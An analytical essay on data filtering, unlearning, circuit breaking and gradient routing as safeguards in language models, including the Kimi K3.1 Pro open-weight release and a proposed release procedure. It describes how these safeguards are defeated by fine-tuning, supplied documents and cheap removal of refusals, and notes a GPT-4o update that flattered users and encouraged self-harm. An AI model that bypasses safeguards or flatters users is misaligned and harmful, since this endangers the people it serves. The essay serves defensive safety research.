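To test the filtered models against retraining, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the WMDP forget set, the collection of papers from which they had drawn the word list. The longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the missing biology but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. Circuit-broken models returned to about the unfiltered level after a small amount of the same training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text instead didn't increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, as one would expect if there was little of it to recover.

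The attack was long by the standards of earlier tests, but it still took little computing time compared with pretraining. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, while pretraining one of the models took more than 15,000 chip-hours. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the 17 hours as the total for all four attack runs and estimate that one run cost about $50. They describe this as enough to reverse the safeguard, which overstates the result, because the filtered models had not caught up when the training stopped. But an attacker could have continued, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would have added very little to the cost.

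In a blog post about the work, O'Brien and colleagues describe their claim as tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness. They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but hope it will be enough against people who have little data. A well-filtered model gives an attacker almost no head start by construction, but whether it resists an attacker with a given budget depends on how much it costs to teach the subject from the beginning. For a model of this size, $50 is enough to teach a substantial part of it.

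The price of the chips doesn't include the cost of the data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training material could be the real obstacle, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates an attacker's costs, since it includes writing the questions, and the papers came from a public database. But WMDP covers only a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and assembling truly dangerous material might take much more expertise. Nobody seems to know how the effort of assembling it relates to what a model would learn from it.

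### Trying to teach false facts

If filtering out hazardous papers helps, training the model on false versions of them might help more, because an attacker would have to correct the errors before teaching the truth. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by having a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors. One version had errors meant to look plausible to a non-expert. In the other, the model replaced the content with thoroughly wrong statements built from high-school cell biology. The researchers then mixed these documents into the final part of training.

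The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions, but the researchers found no convincing advantage over filtering alone. On other tests, the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. Wrong facts can't directly teach right answers, so the researchers suspect that biology-like text made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced inconsistent errors, so the models never learned a coherent false account. A more consistent set of falsehoods might work better.

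### Supplying the missing text

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from summaries of hazardous papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. A search tool could supply such text automatically, though less reliably than the researchers, who provided the right passage for each question.

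Circuit-broken models resisted answering even when the answer was in their context, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also made it harder to draw out answers by putting worked examples in the prompt or perturbing the activations. Filtering and circuit breaking address different weaknesses, so a developer of a closed model has good reason to use both.

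The combination is much less reassuring for an open-weight model, because fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking. When the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the summaries, none of the defences they had tested worked. Filtering and circuit breaking can't count as two independent barriers in a safety case if an attacker can remove circuit breaking by fine-tuning and bypass filtering by pasting in a document.

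In their original paper, O'Brien and colleagues argued that such attacks might not matter much, since anyone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. That depends on how much the model adds to the document. A 2025 chatbot might only have summarised it, but a more capable system could explain it, fill in gaps and do some of the work.

A provider of a closed model could also use this weakness by training one filtered model for everybody and connecting it to a restricted database only when an approved researcher is using it. The model could then help with legitimate virology without storing the knowledge in its weights.

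### What filters get wrong

Filters miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. On labelled test documents, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure these rates on the actual training data, which would have required labelling a very large sample. They did look at some of the documents the weak filter had removed, including a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a news report about oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about how to hide source code.

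These mistakes had little visible effect, and O'Brien and colleagues came to think that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. But a few general exams might not reveal gaps that a specialist would notice. Even correct removals deprive legitimate researchers of facts they need, as unlearning does, and a better classifier can't fix that.

A filter could miss a hazardous passage in an otherwise harmless document, and the model could still learn from it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in the English web pages it was trained on. Removing every document that might contain a hazardous passage would discard a great deal of useful text.

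One study filtered individual tokens. It used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove the model's medical knowledge while preserving its knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could read those tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than filtering whole documents.

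Rathi and Radford also flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. When the labels were already good, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by removing anything that looks remotely suspicious, but this reduced the models' abilities overall. Rathi and Radford suggest that large enough models could relearn the harmless material from what remained, though this would take more training.

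A filtered model might also be harder to train to refuse dangerous questions, because it might not recognise them. In practice, this depended on the filtering method. After the same refusal training, models trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered harmless ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the placeholder models learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to refuse a whole subject but not to distinguish two topics within it.

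### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has tested filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models trained from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same amount of unfiltered data. At the chosen filter setting, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the general tests.

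They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would give:

1 − (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

The same calculation gives reductions of 42% to 46% for O'Brien and colleagues' models on the full set of WMDP biology questions. The results point in the same direction, but a fall of 2.9 points in a model that could barely answer the questions to begin with is modest evidence. Chen and colleagues left retraining attacks to future work, so their study doesn't show how long the ignorance lasts.

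A developer should judge a filter by training models on its output, not only by its score on labelled examples. Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of classifier on artificial documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, slightly ahead of a much smaller model fine-tuned for the job. Running Sonnet over all the training data would have cost too much, so they tried it as a second check on documents that the small model had flagged. A model trained on the data filtered this way did slightly *better* on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. Real web pages probably differ from the artificial test documents in ways that made the classifier less accurate.

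Some discussions of filtering also mention a negative result from OpenAI, probably from a short passage in the gpt-oss study by Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the gpt-oss training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. They expected it to do better than gpt-oss on biology, but it didn't.

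This result is evidence against halving the biology data, but much weaker evidence against removing a subject entirely. If 100 documents state a fact, halving them leaves 50, which may be enough for a model to learn it. The two models may also have differed in other ways, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of OpenAI's filter for hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues also see a possible benefit, since an attacker might gain little from further pretraining on biology. That may be true of the general biology data that OpenAI reduced, but it is less likely for any hazardous documents that the filter removed completely.

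### Larger models

Most public experiments use models far smaller than those that worry regulators, so it matters whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective with size. They measured this by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. To match the largest model trained with placeholders, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth as much computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

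The figure of 7,000 doesn't mean that an attacker has to work 7,000 times as hard. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, matching the unfiltered model took the placeholder model about 13 times as many tokens as it took a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU. It took the model trained on filtered documents only about 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage over unlearning for document filtering, but the two studies used different models, subjects and measures, so neither study's result should go into a safety case as a general property of filtering.

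Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text. They trained models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with size because the unfiltered models improved faster. They cite Roland and colleagues, who found the same pattern in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

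Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost at most about $80 and, by a rough calculation, took less than 1% of the computation used to pretrain it. The computation needed rose with model size, from 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) at 650 million parameters to 14–24 at 3 billion. If the trend continued, it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but the researchers trained each model only once. The cost estimate leaves out finding the data, because most relevant protein data are public.

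Larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but a larger share in the protein experiments. This may be because every protein model had trained on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Projecting either trend onto a frontier model would be unwise.

The benefit of filtering could also reverse at some point, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter missed, or from a handful of examples in a prompt. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility themselves, and results from models of 1.8 billion parameters can't rule it out.

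### Keeping knowledge in removable parts

Another approach lets the model learn from hazardous text but controls where the learning goes. Gradient routing divides the weights into a general part and a part the developer intends to delete. In its simplest form, the rule during training is:

- on ordinary text, update the general weights;
- on text labelled hazardous, update only the removable weights.

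Before release, the developer sets the removable weights to zero. As in the LACUNA experiments, the developer chooses in advance where the knowledge is stored, so they don't have to search for it.

This may tolerate labelling errors better than filtering. Suppose the removable part has already learned most of a subject from labelled documents. When the network trains on an unlabelled document about the same subject, the removable part helps predict it, which leaves less error for the general weights to correct, so they learn less from it. With filtering, the whole network would learn from that document. But the general weights may still learn some hazardous knowledge, which would survive the deletion, and the developer could then have a redundancy problem again.

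The original form of gradient routing blocks part of the error signal as it travels back through the activations, but some weights outside the removable part still receive updates from hazardous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes selective gradient masking, which blocks the updates to chosen weights directly. In a test of removing biology knowledge from models trained on Wikipedia, this method gave a better balance between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge than the other forms of gradient routing tested.

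Maiwald and colleagues point out that putting the hazardous knowledge in a removable part of the model has a practical advantage over filtering. One training run can produce both a complete model for trusted users and one without that part for everyone else. A developer who filters has to teach the missing subject afterwards to get the complete model, although Rathi and Radford suggest that this needn't take nearly as much compute as starting again.

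*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to larger models, of up to 32 billion parameters, but targets unwanted behaviour learned during reinforcement learning. It freezes the original model and adds two small sets of weights to every layer. The paper makes the method more plausible at scale, but it doesn't test whether the method can confine a scientific subject that a model learns throughout pretraining.

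### Facts, skills and deductions

Filtering seems to work best for knowledge that comes from a fairly small set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this knowledge with what they call propensities, such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. They examined a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to mislead with examples in a prompt. A model doesn't need rare facts to be rude or compliant, so removing documents can't take away its ability to be either.

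Cyberattacks probably fall in between. They depend on some specialised facts, but also on programming and debugging skills that ordinary users want. The main filtering experiments have dealt with biology, medicine and weapons science, but at least one developer has tried filtering out cyberattack material at scale. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed it from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test only modestly.

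As with unlearning, a model may deduce what the filter withheld, and a user might prompt it to do so by asking for a weapon's underlying effect without naming the weapon. The protein experiments offer a little evidence on how far models generalise from related knowledge. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mostly on those families, so the models hadn't readily inferred them from the rest. Fine-tuning on permitted, non-viral data improved the filtered model's predictions about viruses, but they were still worse than those of an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning. However, these models recognise patterns in sequences and don't reason in steps, so they are a poor guide to what a frontier language model could deduce.

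### Whether filtering is enough for open weights

One objection to filtering the training data of closed models is that it may be unnecessary. Even a model without any hazardous knowledge could look it up with a search tool, so the provider has to monitor what the model does anyway, and if the monitoring works, the filter adds little. But monitoring sometimes fails, and filtering may make monitoring easier. Rathi and Radford argue that a model without the relevant knowledge would have to reason at length, which gives a monitor more text to check.

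That reply doesn't help once anyone can download the weights and run the model without a monitor. O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, has become more worried about this case. In autumn 2026 he argued that filtering alone isn't enough to make open-weight models safe, since attackers can retrain the model on relevant data or put the information in the prompt. His experiments had already shown both weaknesses, but he now thinks the paper was too optimistic because it emphasised what filtering could do over how an attacker could defeat it.

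O'Brien also withdrew the argument that a person with a search tool would gain little from the model. It had seemed reasonable in 2025, when he was thinking mainly of chatbots that answer questions. By 2026, AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock helped him a great deal, even though he could already write code himself. Someone who already has the dangerous documents might likewise benefit greatly from an agent that can use them. O'Brien wants developers to invest in ways to stop open models from learning the hazardous material later and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. He regards this as an unsolved scientific problem.

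The people who replied mostly questioned whether developers were making the mistake O'Brien described. One asked which companies treated filtering as a robust solution, having seen few open-weight developers say much about it. Another thought the worry was misplaced because companies that advertised their filters tended to release weak models. O'Brien cited Moonshot, whose model he considered too capable to dismiss. None of these replies offered a way to stop an attacker from combining retraining with supplied text.

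## Deciding whether to release the weights

If filtering alone can't make an open-weight model safe, a developer who has filtered the training data, or made the model unlearn a subject after training, still has to decide whether to publish the weights. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote.

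### What a developer gives up

A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards as people find flaws in them, choose who gets access, or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute. The released model keeps its refusal training, but removing that training is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed it from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for under $200.

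The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the skill or motive to do this, and that highly motivated attackers are the greater concern. It adds that such attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A test of the open model's own capabilities would miss that risk.

The attack budget also grows after release. Suppose the price of computing halves every h years and people will want the model for T years. To cover an attacker who can spend B today, the developer has to test at today's prices with

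B · 2^(T/h).

With invented figures of $100,000, a halving every two years and a useful life of five years, that comes to about $570,000. The formula leaves out better training methods and better data, which may matter more. In *Feyospace-v1* (2026), an independent team of seven trained open-weight models to be better at hacking. Averaged over three models, success rose by about 24% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, and by about 10% on hacking puzzles. One of the team's aims was to bring out abilities that earlier training had left latent or weakened, and an attacker would want to do the same with an unlearned model.

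A large model's size gives some protection for now, because attackers need more hardware to retrain it. The weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Holding them in memory takes about a dozen H200 chips, while two were enough for the retraining attacks on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. But people can rent a dozen chips by the hour, so size makes an attack more expensive without preventing it.

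### How much removal can add

Developers of unlearning methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers tested such methods, the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. They are more hopeful about filtering training data, at least for some subjects. Filtering out a whole field of science seems to leave a lasting gap in the model's knowledge, but filtering out toxic text or a very narrow scientific topic does not. They leave open what happens when a dangerous ability is closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computers is to defending them.

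A lasting gap can still be cheap to narrow, as the $50 attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models showed. A newer method increases the amount of training such attacks need. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on a corpus without medical text and periodically used gradient ascent during pretraining to suppress medical knowledge further. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of such papers as a model that was only filtered. By that measure, it was harder to teach than a model that had never learned the subject. If the same factor applied to the $50 attack, it would cost about $1,000, which is still not much. The method also works by suppression, and attackers may find a training recipe that gets around it, as happened with TAR.

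Outsiders often can't tell which of these protections a developer has used. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open models from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and only gpt-oss came with a tampering evaluation. The other developers may have done such work without reporting it. Even when a developer clearly states that it filtered the data, the claim is hard to check. Cryptographic methods could in principle prove that certain data were left out, but they require far too much computation for a training run of this size.

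### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026 is a rare case of a developer removing hazardous material from a very capable open model and publishing a comparison of the model with and without the removal.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. Between those dates, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released a joint assessment of the model (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which is based on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives credit for partial progress. K3 never reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

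The institutes also ran K3 ten times against a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and it completed the whole attack once. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

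Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 post-trained with substantially more computing power. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking as this training grew. It traced the improvement to security-related text in the data for mid-training (the stage between general pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

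Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports Moonshot's scores for K3 and for an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

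| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if there are 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released model still kept 83% of the improvement over K3 (47.7 of the 57.2 points gained by the model without the cuts).

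The last column is an inference. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, which would be unlikely unless the test has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the released model, with the cuts, solved two fewer tasks than the other. The 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 60–92% for the released model and 71–97% for the other, so chance could easily explain the difference. The improvement over K3 is far too large to attribute to chance.

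Even if the reduction is taken at face value, extra attempts may easily make up for it. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released model would succeed on about 42% of single attempts and the other model on about 54%. Five attempts with the released model would then solve 94% of the tasks, more than the other model solved in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but they are cheap. AISI estimated that one long run against its simulated network cost $46 with one leading open model and $1.19 with another.

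The 81% is also not a measure of danger. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, each of which requires arbitrary code execution, but none of the 41 on ExploitBench. Moonshot's tasks must be easier in some way, either in themselves or because of the help that comes with them. (K3's overall scores, 33.3% and 32%, are close only because ExploitBench counts partial progress.) Running K3.1 Pro through the two institutes' tests would give a much better idea of how far it has advanced.

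The base model is another uncertainty. Maier describes cuts in mid-training and reinforcement learning but mentions none in K3's pretraining. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) refers more broadly to the "training corpus", which doesn't settle whether pretraining was included. If Moonshot started from K3's finished weights, K3.1 Pro probably inherited whatever hacking knowledge K3 had. In that case, it is closer to a model given less extra training in hacking than to one that never learned the subject.

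### Which claims the evidence supports

The weights of K3.1 Pro became public on November 4. Five days later, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. The test measured how often the model refused, so it doesn't show how good the help was or whether the data cuts affected it.

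| Claim | Evidence for K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| Silence when asked | Good for openly harmful requests, but it comes from refusals and not from missing knowledge |
| Silence under any prompt | Contradicted by the 99.4% |
| Resistance within a budget | No retraining test |
| No head start | No retraining test, and no comparable model without security material to set beside it |
| No help to the user | No study with people, and the exploit scores make the claim implausible |

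Moonshot makes none of the last four claims. Its stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The evidence is relevant to that aim, but it can't be the basis for an inability argument.

The missing test is retraining, which Moonshot was unusually well placed to run because it had both the material it had removed and a model trained with that material to serve as the target. It could have fine-tuned the release version on the removed text and tasks and plotted the score against computing power until the score reached 90.5% or stopped rising. A second run using only public data would have shown what an outsider could do. Attackers already had K3, so a third run giving K3 the same training would have shown what the new release added. All three runs would have needed a much larger set of tasks, since 21 are too few to distinguish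 a real effect from luck.

### Why hacking may be harder to remove than biology

Maier takes the K3.1 Pro result as evidence that models learn to attack software from broad coding data. That fits the scores, because the released model lost its security training and still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Someone who writes an exploit has to read unfamiliar code, work out how a program uses memory, and revise a plan after each failure. Ordinary debugging uses most of the same skills, so removing them would make the model too weak at coding for people to want it.

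Hazardous biology seems to depend more on particular facts, so a filter can target the documents that state them. There is much less to target when a model learns an ability from millions of harmless programs.

Hacking and biology also differ in how easily an attacker can restore the ability. Checking a biological protocol takes a laboratory and time, but a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit worked. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model's hacking without any text about hacking. The attacker needs only vulnerable software, and plenty of it is publicly available.

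The contrast is less clear than this suggests, because biology also takes skills, such as troubleshooting an experiment, and cyberattacks also take facts, though an agent can look many of them up. Moonshot's filter missing a lot of security text could also explain the K3.1 Pro scores. Training several models with increasingly strict filters could show which explanation is right. If the exploit score stopped falling while the filter kept removing more security text, the remaining score would probably reflect general coding skill.

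### The case for release

A strong argument for releasing K3.1 Pro is that attackers already had an equally good model in DeepSeek's open model, which solved slightly more tasks on Moonshot's test. If that is right, withholding K3.1 Pro would have denied attackers little. This argument may depend on the cuts, since K3.1 Pro would have outscored the DeepSeek model without them. However, the test had only 21 tasks and each of these gaps is a single task. Nobody seems to have retrained both models to see which is the better starting point.

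Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro is still behind some closed models that have been public for at least three months. This comparison is less convincing because a closed model's provider can monitor and ban users, so an equally capable open model gives an attacker more freedom.

Releasing the weights has real benefits. AISI, which takes the risks seriously, notes that people can run open models privately, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them without worrying that a provider will change or retire them. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, needs access to the weights. Casper and colleagues mention that DeepSeek's release of R1 made independent studies of a near-frontier model possible. Moonshot adds that open models let more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. OpenAI and Anthropic offer vetted defenders special access to their closed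 models, so the security benefit of a release should be counted only for defenders who can't get that access or can't send their code to another company.

Another argument for filtering is that even a partial reduction gives defenders more time. AISI found in July that leading open models trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Defenders with access to the closed models can use that time to fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A filter that held the open model back a little longer would be useful even if it removed no knowledge permanently.

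Moonshot's scores allow a rough guess at how much time its cuts gave defenders. The model without the cuts gained 57.2 points over K3 in about 14 weeks, so the 9.5 points lost to the cuts correspond to a little over two weeks of progress. Measuring by the odds of success, which is fairer near the top of a scale, gives about four weeks. If the DeepSeek model was already as good, defenders gained no time.

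### The case against release

A developer can't take back weights once it has published them, so poor evidence is a good reason to delay release, particularly if a few weeks of testing would improve the evidence.

If each model is compared with those already public, small advances can also add up to a dangerous level of capability, a problem Wallace and colleagues raised about gpt-oss. Moonshot's rule has a similar weakness because it ties the limit to what the best closed models can do. As long as those models keep improving, the rule will eventually permit the release of any ability they have now.

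Partial removal can also give false assurance. Someone who hears that Moonshot took the hacking material out of K3.1 Pro may well conclude that the model can't hack, but it still solves four out of five exploit tasks. A regulator who treated data filtering as a safeguard, without asking for the score afterwards, would have accepted this model. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the score, and a developer that gets blamed for such a result may not publish the next one.

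People who disagree about open weights often disagree about who has the burden of proof. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes a 2024 US government review that concluded the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended building the capacity to monitor the models and act if they became more capable. They have since become far more capable. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI tools that generate malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. AsiaOne reports that the draft was still open for comment, and it isn't clear whether it would cover the weights of a general coding model. Casper and colleagues think the answer depends on the model, because releasing some could enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate power.

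### A procedure for deciding

The tests below start with those that take the least work, so that a developer doesn't run a long retraining study on a model that has already failed.

1. *Set the limit in advance.* The developer writes down the harm, the attacker, the amount of help that would be unacceptable, and a budget that allows for cheaper computing over the model's useful life. The limit should be absolute, and not a position relative to other models. Without one, the release should wait, because no result could count against it.

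2. *Test the model as it stands.* Testers train away the refusals, supply relevant documents and tools, and allow many attempts. If the model exceeds the limit, the developer should stop. What the developer removed no longer matters, because what is left is enough.

3. *Retrain it.* Outside testers attack the model up to the full budget, using both the removed material and public data, and put suitable control models through the same training. If any attack takes the model past the limit, the developer should stop, even if the average attack fails. A developer that expects removal to keep the model below the limit needs this step most.

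4. *Check whether the result means anything.* The developer should delay if the attacker's score was still rising when the budget ran out, if the test has too few tasks, if there was no control, or if only the developer's own staff ran the attacks. It should also delay if the result is close to the limit and the model would be the most capable open one in its field.

5. *Release.* If the model stays clearly below the limit after all this, the developer can publish the weights, together with the attack budget and the best attack. When a result is close to the limit, it also counts in favour of release if existing open models do as well after the same attacks. That comparison shouldn't excuse a model that is over the limit, even though withholding it may prevent little harm, because otherwise each release would justify the next.

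Delaying a release is useful only if somebody learns something from the delay. During the delay, the developer can offer the model through its own service, give the weights to a few vetted testers, and warn the people who maintain vulnerable software. It can also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using such a service to prepare for an open release would typically not want to restrict the data customers train on, because it wants to see what people will do with the weights once they are released. The developer has to watch the service closely and be ready to shut it down, which is still possible before the weights are released.

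By this procedure, Moonshot should have delayed K3.1 Pro. The company had no absolute limit, no published retraining test and probably too few tasks, and nobody outside it had checked the exploit scores when it announced the model. A few more weeks of testing might have shown that K3.1 Pro added almost nothing to what attackers could already do with DeepSeek's model, and Moonshot could then have released it with better evidence.
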